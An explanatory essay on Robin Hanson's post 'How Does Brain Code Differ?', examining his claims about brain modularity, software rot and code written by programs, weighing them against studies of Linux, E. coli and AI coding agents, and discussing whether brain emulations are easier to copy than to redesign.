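# Robin Hanson's "How Does Brain Code Differ?" and the limits of AI self-improvement

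## What does "How Does Brain Code Differ?" argue?

*How Does Brain Code Differ?* is a blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson compares the "code" in human brains with the software that people write. He argues that brain code is less modular, so its parts are harder to change separately, but that it is better integrated and more abstract. He uses these differences to forecast which jobs each kind of code will do in a future economy. Hanson published the post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in January 2019 (on the 21st, according to *Our Future*, a compilation of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website).

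Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He previously worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy in which computer copies of human minds do most of the work, and the 2019 post is set in that economy.

### The question

An "em", short for brain emulation, is a computer model of one particular person's brain. Nobody can make one yet. According to *The Age of Em*, engineers would scan the brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a model that processes signals in the same way. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson described the idea to the journalist John Horgan as porting the software in a specific brain to new computer hardware.

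Until somebody can run brain code on computers, any contest between brains and computers mixes differences in software with differences in hardware. Computer hardware has improved very fast while brain tissue has hardly changed, so some of the machines' gains come from better hardware rather than better software. Ems would remove that advantage, because both kinds of code would run on the same machines. A designer would then choose whichever kind does a given job more cheaply. Added up over all jobs, these choices would largely determine how much of a competitive economy goes to running human-like minds.

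Hanson did not think the outcome was obvious. In August 2017 he polled his Twitter followers on much the same question and reported the results in *Can Human-Like Software Win?*. Only a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly to the familiar kinds. Most expected wholly new categories of software to appear and beat both. From these informal polls, Hanson came to think that people had no specific reason to expect brain software to lose, only a general belief that a lot would change. In the 2019 post, he tries to supply specific reasons for or against brain software.

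### The terms

"Brain code" is Hanson's name for the structures in a human brain that produce behaviour, including what evolution built and what a person learns over a lifetime. "Artificial code" is software that people make, and in 2019 he mostly has in mind programs written by hand. He mentions systems trained on data in only one sentence, where he says that statistical analysis of large datasets produces a few parts of artificial code. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked where neural networks fit, since their behaviour comes from numbers set by training and not from written instructions. The reply, evidently Hanson's, put them in that small class and said that experience with them "doesn't so far tell us much" about how such code differs from other kinds. Neither the post nor the reply explains how the argument would apply to present-day AI.

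Modularity is the degree to which one part of a system can change without forcing changes in other parts. Abstraction means replacing many similar pieces with fewer, more general ones. An abstracted system is shorter to write down, though it may need more computing to run. Improving a general piece helps everywhere it is used.

Rot is the tendency of a system to become more fragile and harder to change as people adapt it to new conditions. Hanson had defended the idea before, in *Why Does Software Rot?*, against the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who offered old and much-patched programs such as Linux as counterexamples. He explained rot there by dividing a system into content, which is easy to add to or change without touching the rest, and architecture, which is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change, until starting over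 is easier. He still held this view in August 2025, when he told Damien Filiatrault in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* that systems rot and that "in the end we usually just throw them away."

One commenter, a programmer, objected that "rot" in this sense conflates two kinds of adaptability. A system may adapt well by its own operation and still be very hard for an outsider to modify. Programmers use "rot" only for the difficulty of modification, and by that standard, the commenter wrote, brain code is "close to maximally rotten". The reply accepted that the two kinds of adaptability differ and asked for rules of thumb to tell them apart. The objection is a good one, because Hanson's evidence that old brain systems do not rot is that people still learn well with them. That is evidence that the systems adapt by their own operation, but someone who wants to redesign minds needs systems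 that an outsider can modify.

### The differences

The most important difference for the argument is that brains are more tangled than programs. Brains have identifiable parts but dense connections throughout, and Hanson doubts that anyone could divide a brain into smaller units that do useful work alone. Brains also survive local damage much better than programs do. They work as if communication were fast and easy within a skull but slow, difficult and unreliable between skulls, which is roughly true.

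Software engineers benefit greatly from separating hardware from software, learning from doing, memory from processing, and the address of a stored item from the item itself. Brains make little use of any of these separations. A program can be moved to another machine because it is distinct from the machine, but brain code has never been able to move this way.

Brains and artificial code also differ in speed. A brain has a huge number of slow units working at once, while most hand-written code in 2019 ran on a few fast units that took one step after another. The brain's arrangement suits some jobs, such as detecting the sight and sound of a predator together. But it is inefficient for the general-purpose thinking that Hanson cares about most, because a person does that thinking slowly, step by step, and uses the whole brain for each step of a simple sequential procedure.

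Brain code is also very old and is the product of an enormous amount of search, whereas programmers started from almost nothing a few decades ago. Its older layers show little sign of rot, although what a person learns on top of them becomes less flexible with age. Brain code is also general, which Hanson measures by earnings. Human brains still earned the vast majority of wages, far more than all artificial code combined, and AI software earned much less than artificial code as a whole.

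### Why modularity matters

When a change in one place forces changes in many others, Hanson speaks of a "design change cascade". He gives no numbers, so the following arithmetic is an illustration and not part of his post. Suppose a programmer alters one part of a payroll system, and each alteration forces *r* further alterations on average. The first brings *r* repairs, those bring *r* × *r* more, and the expected total is

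1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), for *r* below 1.

At *r* = 0.5, the programmer should expect to make 2 alterations in all, counting the first. The expected total rises to 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, and becomes infinite at 1. A small increase in entanglement therefore adds far more alterations in a tightly entangled system than in a loose one.

The same arithmetic shows how abstraction can reduce the number of alterations. Suppose one tax rule appears in twelve separate places in the payroll system. A change in the law then requires twelve first alterations, which at *r* = 0.5 makes 24 in total. If the programmer had put the rule in a single shared routine, there would be only one first alteration, but *r* would probably be higher because more of the system would depend on that routine. At *r* = 0.9 the shared version needs only 10 alterations, though above roughly 0.96 it needs more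 than 24. A system can therefore be both tightly bound together and well organised, as Hanson thinks the brain is.

### How the difference arose

Hanson argues that evolution had only a limited amount of brain tissue to work with, because tissue takes up volume and burns energy. Since brains never separated software from hardware, this also limited how much code they could hold, far more tightly than memory limits programmers. Evolution could add an ability by growing more brain, deleting something old, or finding a more compact way to represent what was already there. Growing more brain took space and energy, and deleting old code meant losing what it did, so over a very long time selection favoured the third option. Variation and selection kept finding better ways to organise and integrate existing code, including better abstractions. This search was slow and used a lot of resources, and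 it produced code that is compact, general and hard to pull apart.

Programmers are in nearly the opposite position. When they need something done, they first look for existing code that they can use with light edits. If there is none, they think briefly and write new code. Memory is plentiful, so they don't have to delete old code. They limit links to other code because links cause trouble later, and they put some thought into organisation, though not much. Hanson thinks this is sensible because code that will soon rot isn't worth years of work on its architecture. Loosely organised code also rots sooner, which makes careful organisation even less worthwhile. Refactoring, which means reorganising a program's high-level structure without starting again, delays the full rewrite and is often worth the effort.

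The way people write programs also favours modular code. A programmer imagines what a small piece of code will do, edits it until the imagined result is right, and occasionally runs it to check. This works when the pieces have sharp boundaries and few outside connections. On this account, human brains can write modular code because it is the only kind whose behaviour they can predict.

Hanson thinks this account explains most of his list, including the brain's generality, its slow rot and its resistance to being split up. He also connects it with the brain's layout, which tends to shift gradually from handling concrete detail at the rear to handling abstractions at the front. He drew this from reading he did the year before for *Separate Top-Down, Bottom-Up Brain Credit*. The account also suggests an answer to a puzzle in another 2018 post, *More Than Death, Fear Decay*. If every complex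 system rots as it adapts, life should have lost its ability to adapt long ago, yet generalist species have kept theirs. Hanson guessed then that preventing rot had required some large, continuing use of resources. Those resources may have gone into a long search for good organisation.

Hanson says that better abstractions in code generally lead to better organisation, and so to more effective modularity. A few paragraphs later, he says the brain has better abstractions but lower modularity, which needs more argument than he gives. Both claims can be true if a shortage of space makes several functions share the same circuits, since sharing saves room but also ties the functions together. He probably means this, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

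Redundancy is harder to fit into this argument. Abstraction, as Hanson defines it, reduces redundancy, yet he suggests that redundancy is part of why brains withstand damage. *General Evolvable Brains*, also from 2018, explained human generality by redundancy. It described the brain as an extra-large toolbox of mental modules, each perhaps finely made, with little overall structure, and said that for many jobs one might throw away 50% to 90% of an em's brain before performance suffered much. Some of the parts that one job doesn't need are used in others. But the 2018 post also says the brain can do most tasks in a great many different ways, and a brain under relentless pressure to economise on code should not carry so many duplicates. The 2019 post does not mention the earlier explanation or say which of the two accounts should be revised.

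### Code that writes code

To set up a test, Hanson classifies code by what wrote it. Evolution wrote brain code and brains write artificial code, so he calls artificial code "code-squared" and whatever artificial code writes "code-cubed". The standard example of code-cubed is the output of a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into instructions a machine can run.

Hanson predicts that code-cubed is even more modular than hand-written code, less well organised, and quicker to rot. A human author applies a large, integrated brain to each chunk of a program, and the chunk takes on some of that coherence. A program that writes programs has less coherence to pass on. It also writes very fast and has plenty of empty memory, so adding new code is nearly always easier than improving old code. If he is right, people should write any software that needs to stay modifiable for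 a long time.

As evidence, Hanson points out that programmers who change a program's source code recompile it instead of patching the old output. A commenter added everyday cases, such as code that tools generate from a database's layout, which programmers regenerate whenever the layout changes and almost never edit by hand. Hanson welcomed this as expert confirmation, but it is rather weak, because regenerating code takes so little effort that people would do it even if the old output were easy to adapt. He thought data for a proper test should already exist, but he had not found any.

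### Which code gets which job

"How Does Brain Code Differ?" forecasts that "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details." In most organisations, lower levels handle narrow matters that change quickly and need fast responses, while higher levels handle broad matters that change slowly. Large programs are organised in a similar way. Narrow, separable, fast-changing tasks suit code that is easy to write and soon thrown away. Tasks that depend on a wide context suit a general, durable package, even if it is hard to alter.

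Hanson also expects brains to have the edge on low-level tasks that are tangled, meaning that they must coordinate with many others. He thinks brains will be hard to replace there, because each kind of code connects most easily with its own kind, and whichever kind already handles a cluster of linked tasks tends to keep it. Artificial code has the advantage on small problems that brains aren't especially good at, and on tasks that a simple sequential procedure can handle, where using a whole brain would be wasteful. It also does better when a task needs fast, precise communication over distances larger than a brain.

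Hanson allows that fully artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as brain code, although if ems arrive first, their descendants may also have improved by then. He measures "long" in doublings of the economy, not years. In *The Age of Em*, he put the unconditional chance that the book would prove a useful guide at 5% or more. He raised that estimate to 80% in July 2019, citing the January account among his reasons.

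### What the post does not claim

Hanson thinks the brain is hard to modify and better organised than anything programmers have written. It was a commenter who called the brain a "multi-million year experiment with spaghetti code" in urgent need of refactoring. Hanson assumes that people will find a way to move brain code onto computers, and asks what happens next. He does not argue in the post that copying a brain is easier than redesigning a mind.

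"How Does Brain Code Differ?" also makes no argument about "foom", a very fast and local rise in one AI's ability, over weeks or even hours, that leaves everything else far behind. Hanson comes closest to the subject in the posts before and after it. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he remarks that people who imagine a superintelligence improving itself indefinitely have probably not thought enough about rot. In the July 2019 post, he calls the risk of a sudden AI advance low, relative to the general pace of change. His main reason is that no single innovation in computer science has come close to the size that such a leap would require. That is a claim about the history of research, and it does not depend on the structure of brains.

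## Do brains and software differ in the way Hanson says?

Hanson gives no measurements in the 2019 post, but other researchers have measured parts of what he describes, some before he wrote it and usually for other purposes.

### Modularity

Neuroscientists who treat the brain as a network usually measure its modularity by how strongly the connections cluster. They sort the nodes into groups, take the share of links that fall inside groups, and subtract the share that chance alone would put there. The standard score is

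Q = Σ [ *L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ],

where the sum runs over the groups, *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L* is the number inside a group, and *d* is the number of link-ends belonging to that group's nodes. Take eight nodes in two groups of four, with every node linked to the other three in its group and a single link between the groups. There are 13 links, 6 of them inside each group, so Q = 2 × (6/13 − 1/4), or about 0.42. Treating all eight nodes as one group gives 0.

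A high score shows that connections cluster, which isn't quite what Hanson means by modularity. He is concerned with how many other changes one change forces. In the example, the whole second group might depend on a signal carried by the one link between the groups, so a brain could score well on Q and still be very hard to alter one piece at a time. Evidence from brain damage has the same weakness. Lemire points out in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* that a stroke may leave someone blind or unable to walk without doing both. This shows that different abilities depend on different tissue, but not that an engineer could redesign one without affecting the others.

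*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010), by Mark Gerstein and colleagues at Yale, directly compares an evolved network with a large program, although the evolved network belongs to a bacterium. It compares the gene-control network of *E. coli* with the Linux operating system. In the bacterium, each link runs from a gene to one it regulates, and in Linux, from a function (a named piece of program) to one it calls. The team sorted both networks into three levels, as Zimmer (2010) explains in *Linux Versus E. coli*. "Master regulators" control others and nothing controls them, "workhorses" control nothing, and "middle managers" are in between.

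The two hierarchies have opposite shapes. In *E. coli*, fewer than 5% of the genes are in the top two levels, and one or a few genes control each workhorse. In Linux, more than 80% of the 12,391 functions are in the top two levels, and they all rely on a small set of generic workhorses. The team then grouped each master regulator with the nodes it controls, directly or through other nodes, to form a module. Four out of five Linux modules overlapped with others, compared with 5% in *E. coli*.

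Hanson's account would lead one to expect separate modules in the human-made network and a tangle in the evolved one, but the study found the reverse. In *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010), Gerstein attributes this to software engineers saving time and money by building on existing routines. Hanson's argument depends on programmers writing new, separate code, but in Linux they reused old routines. The result is close to his description of brains, in which a few general pieces serve many purposes and tie them together. The study therefore supports his idea that sharing creates entanglement, although in this case programmers did the sharing.

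*E. coli* is also a problem for Hanson's idea that a shortage of space entangled the brain's code. It has only about 4,300 genes but keeps its modules separate. The Yale team attributes this to robustness. A mutation in a gene that many functions share would damage all of them at once, so selection favours separate modules. Brains presumably faced both pressures, but Hanson's explanation includes only the shortage of space.

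None of this settles whether brains differ from software in the way Hanson says. Zimmer himself thought the human genome might turn out to look more like Linux, because a typical human gene has many switches. The comparison also depends on scale. Pang and Maslov (2013) compared whole genes with whole software packages, across about 500 bacterial species and more than 2 million Linux computers. They counted how many systems used each component and found the same distribution in both, a power law with an extra peak near its tail. At that scale, evolution and programmers seem to assemble systems in much the same way.

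The bacterium also bears on a problem in Hanson's account, which relies on redundancy to explain how brains survive damage. *E. coli* survives damage by keeping functions apart, so a fault in one doesn't spread to the others. Hanson can't use that explanation, since he thinks the brain's functions are bound together. He could say that the brain has few duplicate procedures but stores each one across many spare cells, as a company might keep one payroll program on several disks. But that separates the program from the tissue that holds it, and he says brains never separated the two. His claim about redundancy therefore needs repair regardless of what results the measurements of modularity give.

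### Rot

In a 2015 post, Lemire attacked Hanson's idea of rot, which he restated as a law for all software, including advanced intelligences. His counterexamples are among the most heavily modified programs in the world. The name of the Apache web server is a pun on "a patched server". Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for one type of personal computer, and it went on to run much of the internet and become the core of Android. Lemire still programmed in Java through an interface that dated from 1998 or earlier, and thought years of updates had made it more flexible.

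Lemire also explained how such systems stay manageable. By his count, the Linux kernel had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, far more than anyone could remember. But a programmer can quickly trace a fault in a phone's sound to the sound driver, which may be only a few thousand lines long. People do rewrite many programs from scratch, and he attributed a good part of this to taste, especially among the young, because writing code is more fun than reading it.

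Hanson replied in 2016 with his distinction between architecture and content. He thought Lemire's examples had grown old and large because their core architecture never had to change. When an architecture suits a stable problem, people can go on adding content for decades, and a competitor has little reason to start again. When the problem needs a different architecture, a large system can't adapt. His example was Oracle's database, which Lemire had conceded some companies were replacing because it wasn't built to run across thousands of servers. Hanson also thought people start again far too often for youthful arrogance to explain it.

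The reply is reasonable but hard to test, because Hanson can explain whether a program lasted or was replaced by saying afterwards that its architecture did or didn't suit the problem. A real test would require judging the architecture before knowing which programs survived. A commenter added that the reply doesn't distinguish architectures that lost flexibility because people bent them to fit particular content from those that never had the flexibility a changed world demands. Programming languages such as C can look ugly when people use them for purposes the designers didn't foresee, even though nobody damaged them. Only the loss of flexibility is rot, and Oracle looks more like a system that never had the flexibility it needed.

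The history of Linux offers a partial check. With every version available, Gerstein and colleagues found that programmers rapidly rewrote its most connected generic functions, whereas the most connected genes in *E. coli* hardly changed. By Hanson's definition, a function that thousands of others rely on should be architecture, yet these functions were among the parts that changed most. Perhaps they could change internally while the rest of Linux kept calling them the same way, in which case they were partly content. Or perhaps each change took a lot of work and the programmers did it anyway. The version history shows what changed but not how much work each change took, which is what Hanson's claim is about.

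Lemire made the same demand more generally. If rot is real, he wrote, people should be able to measure "software age", and heavily developed programs should age faster than neglected ones. He expected the opposite, but acknowledged that the best projects attract the most work, which would make old programs look healthy even if most programs decay. In his 2025 interview with Filiatrault, Hanson compared software with companies. He said that half the firms in the S&P 500 weren't in it twenty years earlier, that society stays healthy by replacing old firms, and that software may need to be replaced too.

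Another commenter on Hanson's 2016 post raised a more basic objection, that trained networks don't rot at all. Hand-written software is hard to adapt because almost every version between the old program and the new one is broken. A trained network changes through many small adjustments to its weights and keeps working throughout, so it can apply what it learned on one task to the next. The commenter added that human brains improve for decades as they take on new tasks, and blamed their eventual decline on ageing cells.

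Hanson, who evidently wrote the replies, conceded that networks have less architecture than hand-written programs but insisted that they have some. He added that networks had not yet dealt with systems of the relevant complexity, and that they should meet the same trouble once they began to design their own architectures. The point about complexity reflects the networks of 2016. Even so, the commenter's claim is too strong. Machine-learning researchers recognise a failure called loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains on a long series of tasks becomes worse at learning the next one. This looks a good deal like rot, because networks have no ageing cells and the loss comes from adaptation itself. Smooth adjustment keeps a network working at every step, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will go on learning new tasks as easily.

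### Code that AI writes

In 2019, the obvious examples of code-cubed came from compilers and simple generators. Language models now write a lot of software, which provides a better test of Hanson's predictions. The most useful studies follow the same code through repeated changes.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 AI coding agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage and must then extend its own work as the requirements grow. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages and searches by code structure, so an agent that designed its first version around Python has a lot to rewrite. The researchers specify only the program's external behavior and hide their tests from the agents.

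They measure two kinds of decline. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity is the number of independent routes through the function, roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 4 and 16 lines, one with 6 and 25 lines, and one with 20 and 100 lines. Their masses are 16, 30 and 200, so erosion is 200/246, or 0.81. If a programmer splits the big function into four of 25 lines, each with a complexity of about 6, erosion falls to zero.

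Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240, and it handled each of seven options with its own nearly identical pair of branches. No agent passed every test for a whole problem. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages and the core tests at 66.8%. Much stronger models have appeared since.

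For comparison, the researchers took 473 Python projects from public repositories and sampled 13,667 changes from their histories.

| | AI agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

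The growth rates are hard to compare because the steps differ in size. An agent's step is a whole new feature in a small program, and even late in a problem it changes lines equal to about 30% of the code. A human step is one recorded change, perhaps a few lines in a project of a million. The gap is smaller on a fairer comparison, the share of histories in which erosion rose. The human figures also bear on the argument between Lemire and Hanson. Erosion rose in only slightly more than half of the human projects, and the most popular ones averaged 0.37, compared with 0.33 for hobby projects. If ordinary software rots as reliably as Hanson thinks, this measure barely detects it.

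The agents' code matches Hanson's prediction that code-cubed is less well organised, but not his prediction that it is more modular. He expected a fast writer with plenty of memory to keep adding new, separate pieces. The agents did duplicate a lot of code, but they also kept adding new logic to functions that were already too large, which makes a program harder to change in parts.

*SlopCodeBench* measures the structure of code, which does not establish whether the code became harder to change. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that complexity scores are indicators, not validated measures of maintainability, and researchers have long disagreed about how well such scores predict maintenance effort. In the example above, the four small functions might depend on each other so heavily that changing one means changing them all, and erosion would still be zero. The cost of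 each stage is closer to what Hanson has in mind, and it grew by a factor of 2.2 from start to finish, but later stages also involve more code and different requirements. A direct test would add the same new feature to two programs that do the same job, one grown through many changes and one freshly written, and compare the cost.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, comes closer to that design. Some developers wrote code with an AI assistant and some without, and other people then developed the code further without AI. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the earlier use of AI affected the quality of the later code, though one analysis suggested a small improvement when the original author was a habitual AI user. They speculate that assistants steer people towards standard constructions, which the next reader can easily understand. The result is mild evidence against Hanson's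 prediction, because the trial covered only one round of further work and humans still directed the writing of the original code.

Evidence from ordinary projects is harder to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that people and agents change AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, and by smaller amounts. This may be because the files are good, but the study also raises the possibility that developers avoid them because they are hard to understand, or that some of them are unused. Agents do only about 17% of the maintenance on the files they create, so people face most of any difficulty in maintaining them.

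*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) is more pessimistic. It studies projects in which people describe what they want and a model produces nearly everything. It finds that redundant files, unused modules and conflicting logic build up as the model regenerates one part after another without coordination. A compiler, by contrast, rebuilds the whole output from a single source each time. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a process closer to compiling, in which people maintain a specification and AI regenerates the program whenever the specification changes. Rot in the generated code would then hardly matter, just as it hardly matters that compiled code is hard to edit. But the specification would have to stay adaptable, and it could also rot.

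None of these studies tests rot directly. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) proposes a study that would follow AI-written code across releases. It describes existing work as mostly static and short-term, and calls the long-term effects "insufficiently understood".

### Where trained networks fit

Language models are an awkward test of Hanson's prediction, even with better data. Their output is code-cubed by definition, because a model is artificial code. However, his prediction assumed that the writer is itself modular and badly integrated. That fairly describes a compiler or a form generator, but it may be quite wrong for a trained network.

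Hanson's explanation of the brain fits such a network fairly well. Designers usually fix the number of weights before training, so everything the network learns has to share a limited space. Training is a long and costly search for weights that do many jobs at once. As in a brain, the same weights store what the network has learned and do the processing. One important difference is that anyone with the file can copy a network to another machine. Still, if scarce space and long search produced integrated code in brains, they should have produced something similar in the network. Hanson doesn't draw this conclusion.

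His other reason for expecting poor code-cubed, that a fast writer finds adding easier than reorganising, applies fully to language models, and *SlopCodeBench* has some evidence on it. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and overbuilt code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The network was the same, so much of the disorder came from what the researchers had asked for and not from a lack of integration in the writer. However, the share of stages at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases such instructions lowered the starting level of disorder without stopping its growth, though GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish. The agents also began each stage with no memory of the conversation in which they had written the earlier code, and a human programmer who forgot every earlier design decision would probably write messy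 code too.

Hanson has returned to the comparison since 2019. He gave a long interview to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in February 2024 (the date comes from Metacast's *Is AGI Far?*, 2024). Its topics included how ems compare with language models, how brains compare with old software, rot in both, and parallel processing in language models and brains. In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said of language models that "there's still a vast space of what they could become". He finds ems much easier to predict, because people already know so much about human brains. If he is right about language models, the programs they wrote in early 2026 are weak evidence about code-cubed in general, whether or not those programs fit his prediction.

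## Is copying a brain easier than redesigning a mind?

Hanson was writing about copied brains, or "ems", 25 years before the 2019 post. His case for them makes three claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others. He thinks engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it works, and that they would then find the copy hard to redesign. He has also expected ems to arrive before any other kind of AI reaches human level. The tangled structure of brain code matters mainly for the claim about redesign. Whether engineers can copy a brain depends more on its cells, and whether ems come first depends on how fast other AI improves.

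### Copying without understanding

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared copying a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or platform instead of writing a new one. A programmer who knows the original language can port a program without understanding how it works. In a brain, the "language" would be the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would learn how each kind of unit responds to its inputs before they scanned and modelled a whole brain. If the model of each unit is good enough, the model brain should respond to the world much as the original did, even if nobody can explain why.

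Hanson later adopted the word "emulation", which suggests a closer comparison. An emulator is a program that makes a new computer imitate an old one. Suppose a company has lost the source code of a payroll program with a million instructions, and the old machine has only 200 kinds of instruction. An engineer who reproduces those 200 kinds correctly can run the whole program on a new machine without reading any of it. To redesign the program, the engineer would have to work out what the million instructions do together. Copying is much easier than redesign when a system has many parts but few kinds of part, so the case for copying a brain depends heavily on whether the brain is such a system.

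Hanson gave his reasons for thinking so in *The Age of Em* and again in *How To Not Die (Soon)*, a post from January 2020. Engineers insulate the wires in electronic devices so that other physical processes don't disturb the signals, and Hanson expects evolution to have done something similar in brains. Most of a brain cell's complexity comes from single-celled ancestors, and evolution changed it only slightly when it joined cells into large bodies. Researchers should therefore be able to "follow the wires" and ignore most other activity in the cell, as they did when they made artificial eyes and ears. He thought tracing all the brain's signals this way might take a century or more. A scan wouldn't need to record the brain's activity at any one moment, because people whose brain activity stopped in extreme cold have revived normally.

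This argument relies on modularity, although Hanson thinks brains have little of it. The two views are compatible because they concern different levels. Each cell might exchange only a few kinds of signal with its neighbours, while the circuits that the cells form are too entangled for anyone to redesign.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doubts that cells are so simple. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he agrees that the work should start with mapping a human brain's connections, which he thinks is the slow and expensive part. But he expects a model built up from cells to fail unless its builders also understand what the brain's circuits do.

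One of his examples is the release of milk. While a young animal suckles, the neurons in its mother's brain that make the hormone oxytocin all fire together every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into her blood, which triggers the release of milk. Someone following Hanson's plan would record the connections between these neurons and how each responds to its inputs. But no synapses or electrical junctions link them, so nothing in the wiring would make the simulated neurons fire together and produce the pulse. In the animal, the neurons instead release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others needed decades to build a model that reproduced the pulses, although they could reach the cells easily and knew exactly what behaviour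 they had to explain.

Another example is taste aversion, which depends on timing. An animal that eats something and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Presumably they affect how the neurons respond to a later signal of nausea. Suppose a researcher tries to predict a neuron's behaviour from its inputs over the previous ten seconds. If the animal ate at noon, a nausea signal at 12:05 and an identical one at 3:00 could have different effects, so the data would seem inconsistent. Byrnes accepts that nobody needs an em with taste aversions. But he suspects that similar slow processes help people return to an idea they had three hours ago, an ability that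 an em doing research would need.

Copying a brain without understanding it could still be possible despite these examples, because Hanson's units have internal states, and a slow chemical process is one kind of state. In his 1994 essay, he warned that early models might fail on details such as how hormones regulate emotion. The examples are stronger evidence against the idea that the brain has few kinds of part. Byrnes suggests that it may have about as many kinds of low-level component as it has functional circuits. He puts the number of circuits at a few thousand at most, because only about 20,000 genes specify the brain and the rest of the body. If he is right, copying loses much of its advantage over working out how the brain functions.

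Byrnes also points out that builders who don't know what a group of cells is for can't tell which missing detail is spoiling their simulation. They could still judge the finished em as Hanson would, by talking to it and giving it work. They would learn whether the copy had failed, but not how to repair it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed avoiding cell models. Researchers would record a mouse's behaviour in great detail, train a network to act the same way, and then learn to predict such networks from brain scans. This might work, but the result would be a trained network that imitates a brain, so it would no longer be clear whether ems and other AI were competing technologies.

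### Changing the copy

Byrnes would like to be wrong that copying a brain requires understanding it, because people couldn't turn a copy they didn't understand into something more dangerous. If they do have to understand the brain to copy it, they will be able to alter the copy from the start. They might give it ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or replace its human drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. His objection to copying is therefore also an objection to Hanson's claim about redesign.

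*The Age of Em* assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when ems arrive. Hanson concludes that nobody will be able to reorganise ems usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks", although he imagines about a thousand useful ones. In his *Book review* on Bayesian Investor, the blogger Peter McCluskey says the book allows these tweaks to produce moderate improvements, "at most doubling IQ", before returns diminish. The 2019 account of brain code may explain the diminishing returns. Engineers would first find the changes that work in isolation, and later improvements would require changing many connected parts at once. Hanson also argues that such improvements would have only small effects on his forecasts. McCluskey finds his reasons somewhat plausible but expects them to convince few sceptics.

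Hanson defended the assumption on a mailing list in June 2016, in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016). He asked readers to imagine receiving dozens of badly organised financial programs from decades ago, all doing similar jobs, with only the object code that machines run and not the text that programmers wrote. Extracting a general financial system from these examples would be very hard, and he thought extracting a generic mind from human brains would be hard in the same way.

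Rafal Smigrodzki, another list member, replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles. He cited devices that read brain signals through a few hundred electrodes and move a limb, bypassing the spinal cord and several brain structures. Hanson answered that this didn't show that brains are more modular than most software, and that nobody knows how few principles organise them. He was right about the devices, because bypassing a structure is much easier than redesigning it. But Hanson had no measurements either, and his comparison of brains with old financial programs assumes that brains are entangled, which Smigrodzki disputed.

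Hanson has also changed his explanation of why brains resist redesign. In 1994, he wrote that evolution mostly left old brain systems alone and wrapped new modules around them. In 2016, he compared the brain to "spaghetti object code". By 2019, he thought evolution had continually reorganised the brain into a marvel of integration. Redesign could be hard on any of these accounts, but if the 1994 one is right, engineers might be able to replace the newer modules without disturbing much else.

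The blogger Scott Alexander raises a more practical difficulty in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Brain research is slow today partly because surgeons can't easily open a living brain and experiments on people are unethical. With ems, researchers could try a change on thousands of copies, compare them with unaltered copies, and restore any that the change damaged. They might find valuable changes by trial and error without understanding why they worked. Hanson can't easily dismiss this, since he thinks evolution improved the brain by trial and error too. He can reply that evolution needed an enormous time, but ems could run experiments much faster than animals breed.

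Alexander also argues that small changes could have large effects on society. Employers might apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one region of an em's brain, or control its sense of reward, until it could think only about its task. Such an em need not be more intelligent than a person. But the book predicts how ems will live by assuming that they behave like people, so such changes would undermine its forecasts. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks selection alone would produce similar workers, because employers who can copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" humans, people with little personal life who are content to serve. Hanson predicts that most ems will be workaholics, but he also expects them to have friends and marry.

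### Which comes first

In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale will be ems, within about a century, and that other AI will be less than halfway to human level by then. He based this partly on informal conversations in which experienced AI researchers typically estimated that their own subfields had come 5% to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years. At 5% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years.

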